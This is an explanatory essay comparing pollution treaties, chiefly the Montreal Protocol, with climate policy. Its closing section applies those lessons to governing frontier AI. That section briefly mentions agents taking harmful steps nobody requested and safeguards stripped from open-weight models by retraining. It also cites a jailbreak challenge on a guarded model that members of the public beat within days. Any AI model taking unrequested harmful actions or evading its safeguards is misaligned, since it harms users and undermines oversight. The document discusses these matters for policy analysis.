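Early action on carbon has spread more slowly partly because the countries that acted first accounted for a smaller share of the pollution. The United States still accounted for 29 percent of the world's CFC use in 1985, seven years after its spray ban. The European Union emits only about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, so its example matters more than its own cuts. Other countries could also see from pump-action deodorants that cutting CFCs was cheap, whereas a carbon tax makes fossil fuel more expensive, and other governments can see that voters dislike it.

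Leakage is also a greater danger for carbon. Suppose a carbon price leads European steelmakers, who release 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, to make 1 million tonnes less. If foreign mills replace three quarters of that steel and release 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, emissions fall by 1.8 million tonnes in Europe and rise by the same amount elsewhere, so Europe loses jobs without any reduction in global emissions. Studies of the European carbon market's first decade found little leakage, but carbon prices were low then and factories got most of their allowances free.

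A limit on factories leaves customers free to buy the same product from a place without one. The American and Swedish spray bans avoided this problem because they covered what people could buy. A foreign company could not get around Oregon's law by filling the can in France. The border charge makes European carbon policy more like the spray bans, but only for the goods it covers, and it cannot stop leakage through oil prices. When Europeans burn less oil, the world price falls slightly and people elsewhere burn a little more. A cheaper substitute, by contrast, reduces demand for fossil fuel even in countries with no climate policy.

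## Trade restrictions and payments in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, which limited leakage and made it costly to stay out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that this design is a large part of why the ozone treaty worked and Kyoto did not. He accepts that ozone was the easier problem, because its loss threatened every country and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. But he thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

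### What governments agreed to

The table lists the main dates for CFCs in the 1987 text, as reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). "Outsiders" are countries that have not joined the treaty.

| From | Rule |
|---|---|
| January 1989 | the treaty takes effect, if at least 11 members with two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption have ratified it |
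| July 1989 | members use no more CFCs than in 1986 |
| January 1990 | members stop importing CFCs from outsiders |
| January 1992 | members draw up a list of products that contain CFCs, and later stop importing them from outsiders |
| July 1993 | members use at most 80 percent of their 1986 level |
| January 1994 | members decide whether they can also restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards |
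| July 1998 | members use at most 50 percent of their 1986 level |

Some accounts date the 50 percent cut to 1998 and others to 1999, because the treaty measured consumption over years that began in July. The first year at half the 1986 level was to run from July 1, 1998 to June 30, 1999. The cut would take effect unless two thirds of the members, together accounting for two thirds of all members' consumption, voted to stop it.

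The treaty also discouraged exports to outsiders. If a member made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 20 to an outsider, its consumption counted as 80 tonnes until 1993 and 100 after that. The amended text in UNEP's *Article 4* bans such exports. It also treats a country as an outsider for any substance whose limits it has not accepted, so the trade restrictions apply to each new set of controls. But an outsider that meets the limits and reports its data can be exempted from the restrictions.

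Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay each cut by ten years, provided they stayed below that level. The allowance was generous. At that level, China and India, with about 1.9 billion people, would have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, half of what the world used in 1986. The 1987 text promised developing countries help with new technology but did not commit a specific sum, and China and India did not sign.

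In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' incremental costs, the extra costs of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment and would have spent $1 million on replacements anyway, the fund can pay the other $2 million. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 contributions had reached $2.27 billion, according to Barrett, and they have more than doubled since.

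### When staying out costs more than joining

In the earlier example of twenty similar countries, a CFC ban leaves the country that adopts it $8 million a year worse off and saves each of the others $2 million. A treaty could also require its members to stop trading CFCs and products containing them with outsiders. If any two countries that stop trading lose $1 million each, and *k* of the other nineteen countries are members, a country that joins loses $8 million from the ban plus $(19 − *k*) million from ending trade with the remaining outsiders, while a country that stays out loses $*k* million from ending trade with members.

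| Other members | Loss from joining ($ million) | Loss from staying out ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0 | stay out |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | stay out |
| 13 | 14 | 13 | stay out |
| 14 | 13 | 14 | join |
| 19 | 8 | 19 | join |

The tipping point is 14 other members. Beyond it, each new member makes staying out more expensive, so the rest join. Once all twenty have joined, none wants to leave, and each is $30 million a year better off than if nobody had acted. But below the tipping point, no country wants to join first. One solution is for the treaty to take effect only when 15 countries have ratified it, so that none of them risks being bound by a treaty with too few members. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only when countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. By January 1989, 29 countries and the European Community had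 done so, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union.

Payments make it easier to reach the tipping point. If the members together paid each newcomer $6 million, a country would gain by joining once 11 others belonged. The members could afford this because each newcomer's ban would save every member $2 million.

In the example, members also lose when they stop trading with outsiders, so outsiders might not believe the threat. Barrett argues that the restrictions protected members from leakage, the movement of CFC production to countries outside the treaty. If that had happened, members would have lost business and still suffered the ozone loss, so they had good reason to carry out the threat.

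### Why countries ratified

Membership spread in roughly this way. The OECD counted 163 ratifications by the late 1990s, and the last country joined in 2009. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, is the usual example of a country that joined to protect its trade. Taiwan could not join because the United Nations does not recognize it as a state, but it followed the limits anyway to protect its own trade.

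*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) tried to measure how much countries influenced one another's decisions to ratify. Wagner, who also questioned the data behind the claim that early CFC cuts were self-interested, modeled ratification as a game in which each government decides every year whether to join, and the net benefit of joining grows over time. One country's membership can speed up other ratifications by making joining more attractive, as in the example above, or slow them down by letting other countries rely on its cuts. He used the dates of ratification to estimate which effect was stronger and how large it was. Dugoua summarizes his results as showing that the trade measures encouraged full participation.

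Ratification dates alone make it hard to infer whether countries influenced each other, because they may ratify at about the same time in response to the same news. Between 1988 and 1992, governments learned that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere, rich countries set up the fund, and the first trade restrictions began. China and India joined after all three events. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) extended this kind of analysis to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020, and allowed for countries leaving and for uncertainty about what they would gain when others joined. In the paper's simulations, all countries join a treaty sooner under rules that make each ratification encourage the next.

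Duncan Brack, who studied the trade restrictions, reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether it mattered more to bring countries into the treaty or to prevent leakage. Barrett says members never had to use the restrictions to punish anyone. His theory predicts that a good threat won't have to be carried out, but this also means there is no case in which to observe the punishment working. The United States did not need the threat because it expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The restrictions probably mattered most for countries that exported a lot and worried little about skin cancer.

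### Illegal CFC-11

Restrictions on trade with non-members do not address members that break their promises. The 1987 text left that problem for later, and in 1992 members adopted a procedure for it. Cases first go to a committee, and the country is offered help. As a last resort, members can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member. When Russia said in the mid-1990s that it could not stop making CFCs on time, the other members restricted its exports. Rich countries paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

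A harder case emerged in May 2018, when scientists led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006 and the treaty had banned it everywhere from 2010. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain an increase, because the amount of CFC-11 left in them was shrinking.

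Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese foam makers. Companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 an international team traced part of the increase using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. When the wind blew from eastern China, the samples contained more CFC-11 than before, and weather models suggested that it came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the global increase. Nobody has fully explained the rest, partly because few stations are close enough to other possible sources.

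China had already received about $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC factories. Its government inspected more than a thousand foam companies, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted some offenders. Global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their earlier level. The other members never formally found China in breach, so the treaty's penalties had little visible role in ending the cheating, though China had a reputation and future payments to protect. The cheating lasted about six years before anyone reported it, and air measurements made independently of China's own reports revealed it.

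### Kyoto and Paris

Barrett argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts. He warns that efforts to meet one of these requirements tend to make another harder to meet, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan made their own ratification conditional on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests. Granting this credit brought more countries into the treaty but reduced what it achieved.

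The Kyoto Protocol penalized countries for missing their targets. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much between 2008 and 2012 had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its next limit required its consent, so it could ask for one 130 tonnes looser or refuse any limit. Other members could also bar it from trading emission permits, but this would hurt some of those members, because barring a large seller would raise the price for buyers and barring a large buyer would lower it for sellers.

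Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 25 percent above it. Canada left the protocol in 2012 and paid no penalty.

Barrett compares Kyoto's enforcement with that of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the WTO ruled illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, to begin less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida was likely to matter. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. In this case the injured party could impose the punishment, whereas Kyoto relied on the offender to punish itself.

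The Paris Agreement's pledges are nonbinding, so there is even less to enforce. The United States has left the agreement twice without losing any right to trade with its members. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would face the same trade restrictions as one that had never joined.

Kyoto's payments to developing countries also worked less well than the Multilateral Fund. Its Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet their targets by buying credits for emissions cuts in poorer ones. Buyers paid the market price of carbon rather than the cost of the cuts. Many of the credits came from destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Barrett cites an estimate that eliminating HFC-23 directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved buyers €4.6 billion. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from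 HCFC-22, which gave them a reason to make more of the refrigerant.

### Whether trade restrictions could work for carbon

One objection is that the threat of trade restrictions was believable because CFCs were a small industry. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the treaty's success "remarkably particular." In the twenty-country example, suppose cutting emissions leaves a country $25 million worse off instead of $8 million. Even if all nineteen others have joined, staying out costs only $19 million, so there is no tipping point. Doubling the trade losses would restore the tipping point, at 16 other members, but would also double what members lose by carrying out the threat. Barrett agrees that harsher punishments are usually less credible. He also thinks poorer countries would see broad trade restrictions as illegitimate and might retaliate.

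Checking the goods would be difficult too. Experts advised the Montreal members that it was impractical to restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them, and the members dropped the idea. A tonne of steel contains no trace of the carbon dioxide released in making it, so a carbon rule would need the same kind of check on far more goods. Europe is attempting such checks for its border charge on a few materials, but the charge is meant only to offset the difference in carbon costs, not to punish countries for staying out.

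In reply, Barrett proposes dividing the problem into separate treaties, each with its own trade restrictions and payments. He suggested in 2008 that HFCs and two other groups of industrial gases would do better under an agreement like Montreal than under Kyoto, and in 2016 governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Aluminum was his leading candidate among industries. Twelve countries made 82 percent of the world's supply, ten companies made more than half, and there were only two smelting technologies to regulate. Producers would want the rules applied to foreign competitors, and poorer countries would receive help to comply. He and his co-authors repeated the proposal in 2023 in the Institute of Directors article *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*. They noted that smelters could replace the carbon anodes responsible for much of their carbon dioxide emissions.

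But aluminum production causes only about 2 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Steel and cement, which Barrett also suggests, would add considerably more. Power plants are the largest source of carbon dioxide, and countries rarely trade electricity, so a trade restriction would give them little reason to clean up their plants. Barrett would leave cuts in power plant emissions to national governments and have countries share the cost of research into cleaner technology.

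## Pairs of pollutants that separate the explanations

Unlike the climate treaties, the ozone treaty restricted trade, but ozone depletion and climate change also differ in cost, substitutes, producers and victims. Because CFCs met most of the favorable conditions and carbon dioxide met few, nearly every explanation seems to fit. The nine conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 2⁹, or 512, ways, and four pollutants can show at most four of those combinations.

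In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested dealing with this problem by finding two cases that differ in only one condition and seeing whether the outcome differs too. No two pollutants are that similar, but some pairs share several conditions. If governments controlled only one pollutant in a pair, the conditions the two share can't explain the difference.

### Sulfur and carbon from the same smokestacks

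A coal plant releases sulfur dioxide and carbon dioxide from the same fuel and through the same smokestack, under the same owners and the same government.

| Power plant emissions | 1990 | 2005 | 2010 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, sulfur dioxide (million short tons) | 15.2 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| United States, carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| China, sulfur dioxide (million tonnes) | – | 13 | 9 | 0.5 |
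| China, carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) | – | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The American sulfur figures for 1990 and 2005 come from the National Mining Association (2024), which counts only coal plants. The later ones come from EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025). The American carbon figures are from government energy statistics, and the Chinese figures are the power industry's own, rounded. Satellite measurements also show a steep fall in Chinese sulfur.

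Between 1990 and 2005, American power plants cut their sulfur emissions by about a third while their carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a third. The contrast was greater in China, where sulfur emissions from power plants fell by about 96 percent after 2005 while carbon dioxide emissions more than doubled. Five state-owned groups ran nearly half of China's generating capacity in those years, so the government had few companies to deal with, but it used that advantage only for sulfur. Having few emitters may have made sulfur easier to cut, but it was clearly not enough to cut carbon dioxide.

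One difference between the gases is that sulfur dioxide is cheaper to remove than carbon dioxide. China paid coal plants with scrubbers an extra 0.015 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about 4 percent of the wholesale price of electricity, and the share of coal capacity with scrubbers rose from about a seventh in 2005 to more than four fifths in 2010. Some plants took the money but left their scrubbers off until officials began checking the monitors. Capturing 90 percent of a plant's carbon dioxide at an optimistic $50 a tonne would add about 0.27 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or three quarters of the wholesale price.

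The gases also differ in where they do harm, since people in Chinese cities breathe the sulfate from Chinese plants. Comparing the two gases therefore supports both abatement cost and closeness of harm as explanations, but doesn't show which matters more.

Carbon dioxide emissions from American power plants fell by about 40 percent after 2005, mostly because cheap gas, and later wind and solar power, replaced coal. This helps to separate the explanations because the harm from carbon dioxide was as distant as before, and no federal limit on carbon from existing plants had taken effect. Cheaper alternatives were enough to produce a large cut, although rules on mercury and sulfur also helped by making old coal plants more expensive to run.

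These gains can reverse. Sulfur dioxide emissions from American coal plants rose by more than 18 percent in 2025, to 705,000 tons, as the Trump administration promoted coal, according to E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*. That total is still less than a twentieth of the 1990 level.

### HFCs and carbon dioxide

HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced CFCs, warm the whole planet wherever people release them, as carbon dioxide does. When a country cuts its emissions of either, most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. But fairly few chemical companies make HFCs, and replacements existed for many uses by 2016. That October, after seven years of negotiation, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol.

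The table gives the main steps of the Kigali Amendment, with the final cuts taken from the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Each cut is a percentage of a baseline that includes an allowance for HCFCs, so many developing countries could still increase their HFC use at first.

| Countries | Limits begin | First 10 percent cut | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2019 | 2019 | 85 percent by 2036 |
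| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 2029 | 80 percent by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 2032 | 85 percent by 2047 |

By November 18, 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. World production and consumption of HFCs were growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat expected that without the amendment, HFC emissions would rise from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The Secretariat projects that the cuts will prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

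Sulfur had seemed to support the explanation that governments act faster when the harm is close, but they also accepted binding limits on HFCs, whose damage is about as remote as carbon dioxide's. Distant harm therefore doesn't always prevent an agreement. The comparison between HFCs and carbon dioxide favors explanations based on substitutes, low cost and few producers, but it can't separate their effects because HFCs had all three.

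HFCs can also be used to compare two treaties that covered the same gases. The Kyoto Protocol had included them since 1997 among several greenhouse gases that rich countries could trade off against one another, and HFC use kept growing. It peaked only after the Kigali Amendment set a separate limit on HFCs and extended it to developing countries, with help from the Multilateral Fund. Better refrigerants had also come onto the market by then, so the amendment can't explain all of the change. The threat of lost trade may have mattered less than it did for CFCs, because Kigali's ban on trade with countries that haven't joined starts only in 2033.

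Enforcement also has gaps. Scientists measure more HFC-23, the byproduct of refrigerant factories that once earned carbon credits, than would be expected from what countries report. In November 2026 governments asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. They did agree on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–29, including $360 million in new money.

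### American policy on HFCs in 2026

The United States has treated HFCs and carbon dioxide differently even under the same president. A federal appeals court ruled that EPA could not use its powers over ozone-depleting chemicals to make companies replace HFCs, according to JD Supra. Congress then passed, and Donald Trump signed, a 2020 law that cuts HFC production and use by 85 percent by 2036. The law follows the Kigali Amendment's schedule, according to E&E News' *Trump punts climate rule in hopes of lowering food prices*. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 with votes from both parties.

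In his second term, Trump has left the Paris Agreement and repealed the legal basis for limits on carbon dioxide from cars, but he has only slowed parts of the HFC program. In May 2026 EPA relaxed its rules for new cooling equipment. Until 2032, EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) allows new supermarket systems to use refrigerants that warm the climate up to 1,400 times as much as carbon dioxide. The earlier limit was 150 or 300 times, depending on the system. EPA expects the whole rule to save $976 million by 2050. The limits on total production remain. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the program (Kurt, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*, 2026), and on October 1 EPA signed the notice allocating allowances for 2027.

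American manufacturers were among the main opponents of the EPA's HFC delay. Chemnick (2026) reports in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* that HillPhoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to prepare for the original deadlines. John Hurst, who heads the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, told her that the delay meant "rewarding the companies that did not invest." DuPont helped organize his group, under a different name, in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs.

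*California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that several manufacturers' groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and a coalition of 18 states led by California have sued EPA for delaying a rule on HFC coolants. The dispute is more like the one over leaded gasoline in 1982 than those over carbon dioxide. Refiners who had invested in unleaded fuel helped save the limits on lead, whereas few fossil fuel companies would lose money if a government postponed limits on carbon dioxide.

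### Nitrous oxide and CFCs

Nitrous oxide, better known as laughing gas, also destroys ozone. Some of it turns into nitric oxide (NO) in the stratosphere, which takes part in a cycle much like chlorine's:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The chemist Paul Crutzen described this cycle in 1970, four years before the warning about CFCs. A tonne of nitrous oxide destroys only about 1.7 percent as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11, but people release far more of it. Emissions of about 11.5 million tonnes a year destroy as much ozone as roughly 195,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

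According to the 2022 scientific assessment of ozone depletion, the nitrous oxide that people emitted in 2020 does more than twice as much damage to the ozone layer as all CFC emissions from that year. It accounts for roughly half of the damage from all the ozone-depleting gases that people now emit. The *Global Nitrous Oxide Assessment*, from the UN-hosted Climate and Clean Air Coalition, calls nitrous oxide the most significant ozone-depleting substance emitted today and finds that emissions are growing faster than previously projected. But the Montreal Protocol doesn't limit them, as Inside Climate News' *To Protect the Ozone Layer and Slow Global Warming* points out.

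Both gases thin the ozone layer, and scientists understand how. Almost every country has already joined the treaty, which has expert panels and a fund. If a known danger and a well-designed treaty were enough, governments could have added nitrous oxide to the treaty years ago.

Most of the gas comes from farming. Microbes in the soil turn some of the nitrogen in fertilizer and manure into nitrous oxide, and the amount depends on the soil, the weather and when farmers spread them. Regulators would have trouble measuring these emissions on hundreds of millions of farms. They could instead limit the output of fertilizer factories, which are far fewer, much as the Montreal Protocol limited CFC producers rather than refrigerator owners. But crops need nitrogen, and no other element can take its place. Typically only about 1 percent of the nitrogen that farmers apply ends up in nitrous oxide, so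 a cap on fertilizer sales would be a crude way to reduce emissions and could also reduce harvests. The lack of a substitute therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of farmers.

Factories that make nitric acid and adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, also release nitrous oxide. There are few of them, and they can destroy the gas cheaply before it leaves the plant. Most large adipic acid producers installed equipment to do this in the 1990s, although no treaty required it. Many newer Chinese factories have not installed it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, the group that investigated illegal CFC-11 in China, wants the Montreal Protocol to control nitrous oxide, starting with industrial emissions. It estimates that this would prevent emissions equivalent to 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

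However, nitrous oxide emissions in 2020 did only a little more than a fifth as much damage to ozone as CFC emissions did at their peak in 1987, and the ozone layer is recovering anyway. Governments may be leaving nitrous oxide alone partly because it is less urgent than CFCs were.

### Leaded fuel for cars and for small planes

Most small piston-engine planes in the United States still burn a leaded fuel called 100LL ("low lead"). A gallon can contain about 2 grams of lead, some twenty times the limit for leaded car fuel after 1986. The additive is tetraethyl lead, the same one used in cars, and it harms children in the same way, so better proof of harm can't explain why the United States stopped using it in cars first.

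Cars needed unleaded fuel to protect their catalytic converters, but planes have no part that requires it. Many plane engines do need high-octane fuel, because knock can destroy an engine in flight. Pilots wanted an unleaded fuel that any piston plane could use without paperwork or modifications. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now considers this "not feasible," according to *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, from AOPA, the largest American pilots' association. Nearly every plane will need at least new labels, an addition to its manual and a logbook entry. Some may need new pistons or a new engine.

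Under a 2024 law, the United States is supposed to stop using leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), published in July, acknowledges that the agency can't yet draw up a comprehensive plan because it doesn't know which fuels will be on the market, what they will cost owners or whether pilots can mix them. *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA is comparing three candidates and expects to finish in spring 2027. Each can mix with 100LL, the leaded fuel now in use, but none of the makers currently supports mixing its fuel with a competitor's. If the new fuels prove incompatible, a pilot might land at an airport that doesn't sell one compatible with the fuel already in the tank.

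The FAA has not set a detailed schedule for the national changeover. It also hasn't decided how many airports must sell unleaded fuel before sales of 100LL can end, according to Ryan's *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* (2026).

The lack of a substitute no longer fully excuses the use of leaded aviation fuel. In 2022 the FAA approved an unleaded fuel, G100UL, for every spark-ignition airplane engine. The environmental law group Earthjustice objects in *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) that some 175,000 planes may still use leaded fuel although approved alternatives exist for nearly all of them. But owners must buy individual permission to use G100UL, and only 212 airports sell any unleaded aviation fuel. Even where unleaded fuel is sold, many pilots don't buy it. Walsh reports in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded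 Avgas Sales* (2026) that an airport in San Diego sold more than 1 million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering an unleaded one.

EPA made large gas stations offer unleaded fuel for cars, whereas the 2024 law requires airports that sold leaded fuel to keep it available until 2030 or until they offer a suitable replacement. The comparison supports the converter explanation and suggests that a substitute spreads slowly if nobody has to use it. But planes burn only about a thousandth as much gasoline as road vehicles, so refiners would gain less from a new fuel and the public would gain less from a ban.

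### Which pollutants met which conditions

The table describes four cases at the time governments adopted important limits: CFCs around 1987, American car fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, American power plants in 1990, and HFCs in 2016. The other columns describe conditions in 2026. Some entries are judgments, especially those on cost, which governments often learned only after acting.

Carbon dioxide now has both proof of harm and early movers, so these don't distinguish it from the successes. Trade penalties and equipment that can't tolerate the pollutant helped in particular cases, but American power companies cut sulfur without either. Low cost and available substitutes match the results best, though their effects are hard to separate because a cut is usually cheap when there is a good substitute.

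| Condition | CFCs | Lead in car fuel | Sulfur dioxide from power plants | HFCs | Nitrous oxide | Lead in aircraft fuel | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large polluter gains by acting alone | yes | yes | yes, in hindsight | unclear | unclear | probably | disputed |
| Substitute or cleaner process on sale | for about half of use | yes | yes | for many uses | only for factories | at few airports | for most electricity and cars |
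| Useful equipment can't tolerate it | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Low cost | yes, for the first half | yes | yes | yes | only for factories | unknown | only for some uses |
| Few producers or emitters | yes | yes | hundreds of plants | yes | only for factories | yes | many emitters, fewer fuel producers |
| Firm proof of harm | not yet | growing | for lakes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Harm close to those who pay | partly | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | very little |
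| Early movers | yes | yes | yes | yes | few | a few airports | yes |
| Treaty with trade penalties | yes | no | no | from 2033 | no | no | no |
| Result by 2026 | almost gone | gone from cars | down 95 percent since 1990 | use peaked in 2023 | emissions rising | goal of 2030 | emissions near their peak |

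## Controlling AI at its source: producers, substitutes and the cost of restraint

Some pollutants were easier to control because they had few producers and available substitutes, and were cheap to reduce. Advanced AI also has few producers, but only until a developer publishes its model for anyone to copy. There is no proven general substitute for advanced AI. Some safety measures are affordable, but a long delay could be very expensive, especially for a company whose rivals continue development.

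### From one machine maker to hundreds of millions of users

Developers train the most capable models, known as frontier AI, on large numbers of specialized chips. ASML, a Dutch company, alone sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on them. TSMC, which makes chips in Taiwan for other companies, took a record 72.5 percent of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher.

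| Stage | Who controls it | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | more concentrated than CFC production |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, with 72.5 percent of contract revenue | CFC production |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, with more than half of computing power | CFC production |
| Ownership of AI chips | five American companies, with 71 percent of computing power | CFC production |
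| Training frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others | CFC production |
| Running a published model | anyone with suitable hardware | burning fuel |
| Using AI services | hundreds of millions of people | burning fuel |

The ownership figure, from the research group Epoch AI, covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025. Their share was 63 percent in early 2024. DuPont, by comparison, had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity.

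Officials can also count chips, much as they counted tonnes of CFCs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed treaties and finds that most would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. Supporters of this approach point out that computing power is a physical resource that governments can detect, measure and withhold.

But a rule that covered only frontier developers would miss many chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other users, although the leading developers' share is growing. Even a ban on making new chips would leave existing ones running for years, just as old refrigerators kept using CFCs after production ended.

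### Models that anyone can copy

The owner of a leaking refrigerator had to buy more CFCs, so closing the factories eventually affected every user. A trained AI model, however, is a file. If a developer releases it as an open-weight model by publishing its parameters, people can copy it for almost nothing and run it without the developer's permission. They can also retrain it to remove many of its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Governments can therefore control such a model at its source only before the developer publishes it.

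Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers alone stopped, Chinese developers might catch up in about seven months, or somewhat later if they depend on learning from American models.

Training also gets cheaper as developers find better methods. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

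*C*ₜ = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today and *r* is 3. A treaty that capped training at 10²⁵ calculations would prevent anyone from building it now, but in a little over two years a developer could build an equally capable model within the cap. It is as if the cost of building a CFC factory fell by two-thirds every year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, which would bring more developers under the rules each time.

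The cost of using a model of a given ability seems to be falling even faster. OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that it had been dropping about 40-fold a year, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*.

### What could replace a frontier model

HFCs do much the same job as CFCs without the chlorine that destroys ozone. Some AI researchers similarly want to build useful systems that don't pursue goals. Developers increasingly sell agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions and may take harmful steps that nobody asked for. A system that only predicted or advised would have less opportunity to do so.

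In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed one such design, which he calls Scientist AI. It would look for explanations of the available data and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without trying to bring about any outcome. People could use it for research or to check an agent. For example, before the agent ran a command, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would destroy someone's data, and a simple program would block the command if that probability was above 1 percent. There is little evidence so far that such a system could do the long, open-ended tasks for which companies buy agents.

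The evidence for narrow systems is much better, but only for narrow tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins well enough that two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other specialized systems forecast the weather. These tasks have plenty of past data and clear right answers. Writing software or solving customers' problems requires a system that can handle tasks its designers did not foresee, and no collection of narrow tools has been shown to replace a general model for this work.

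Customers also pay for AI that can act. Language models began as text predictors, and developers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, partly to make them better at acting. Even without such training, a programmer can turn a good predictor into an agent. The program prompts the model for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. An AI adviser that needed a person to approve every step would be safer but slower, and a poor substitute for the 10,000 agents that OpenAI assembled to tackle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

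Removing goals would also do little about deliberate misuse. As OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges, the abilities that help a defender find and repair a security flaw can help an attacker exploit it. The capability being sold is then also the source of the risk. This makes AI more like coal than CFCs, because the carbon that makes coal useful also warms the climate. OpenAI reserves some of its strongest cyber and biology tools for vetted customers, which limits who can use them but doesn't make them less dangerous.

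The most ambitious substitute would be a powerful system with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Finke describes a proposal to extract the algorithm a trained model has learned, state a safety requirement precisely and prove that the algorithm meets it. Many developers think this is unworkable. Testing offers much weaker assurance. In one trial Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer ten harmful questions, and nobody got answers to all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

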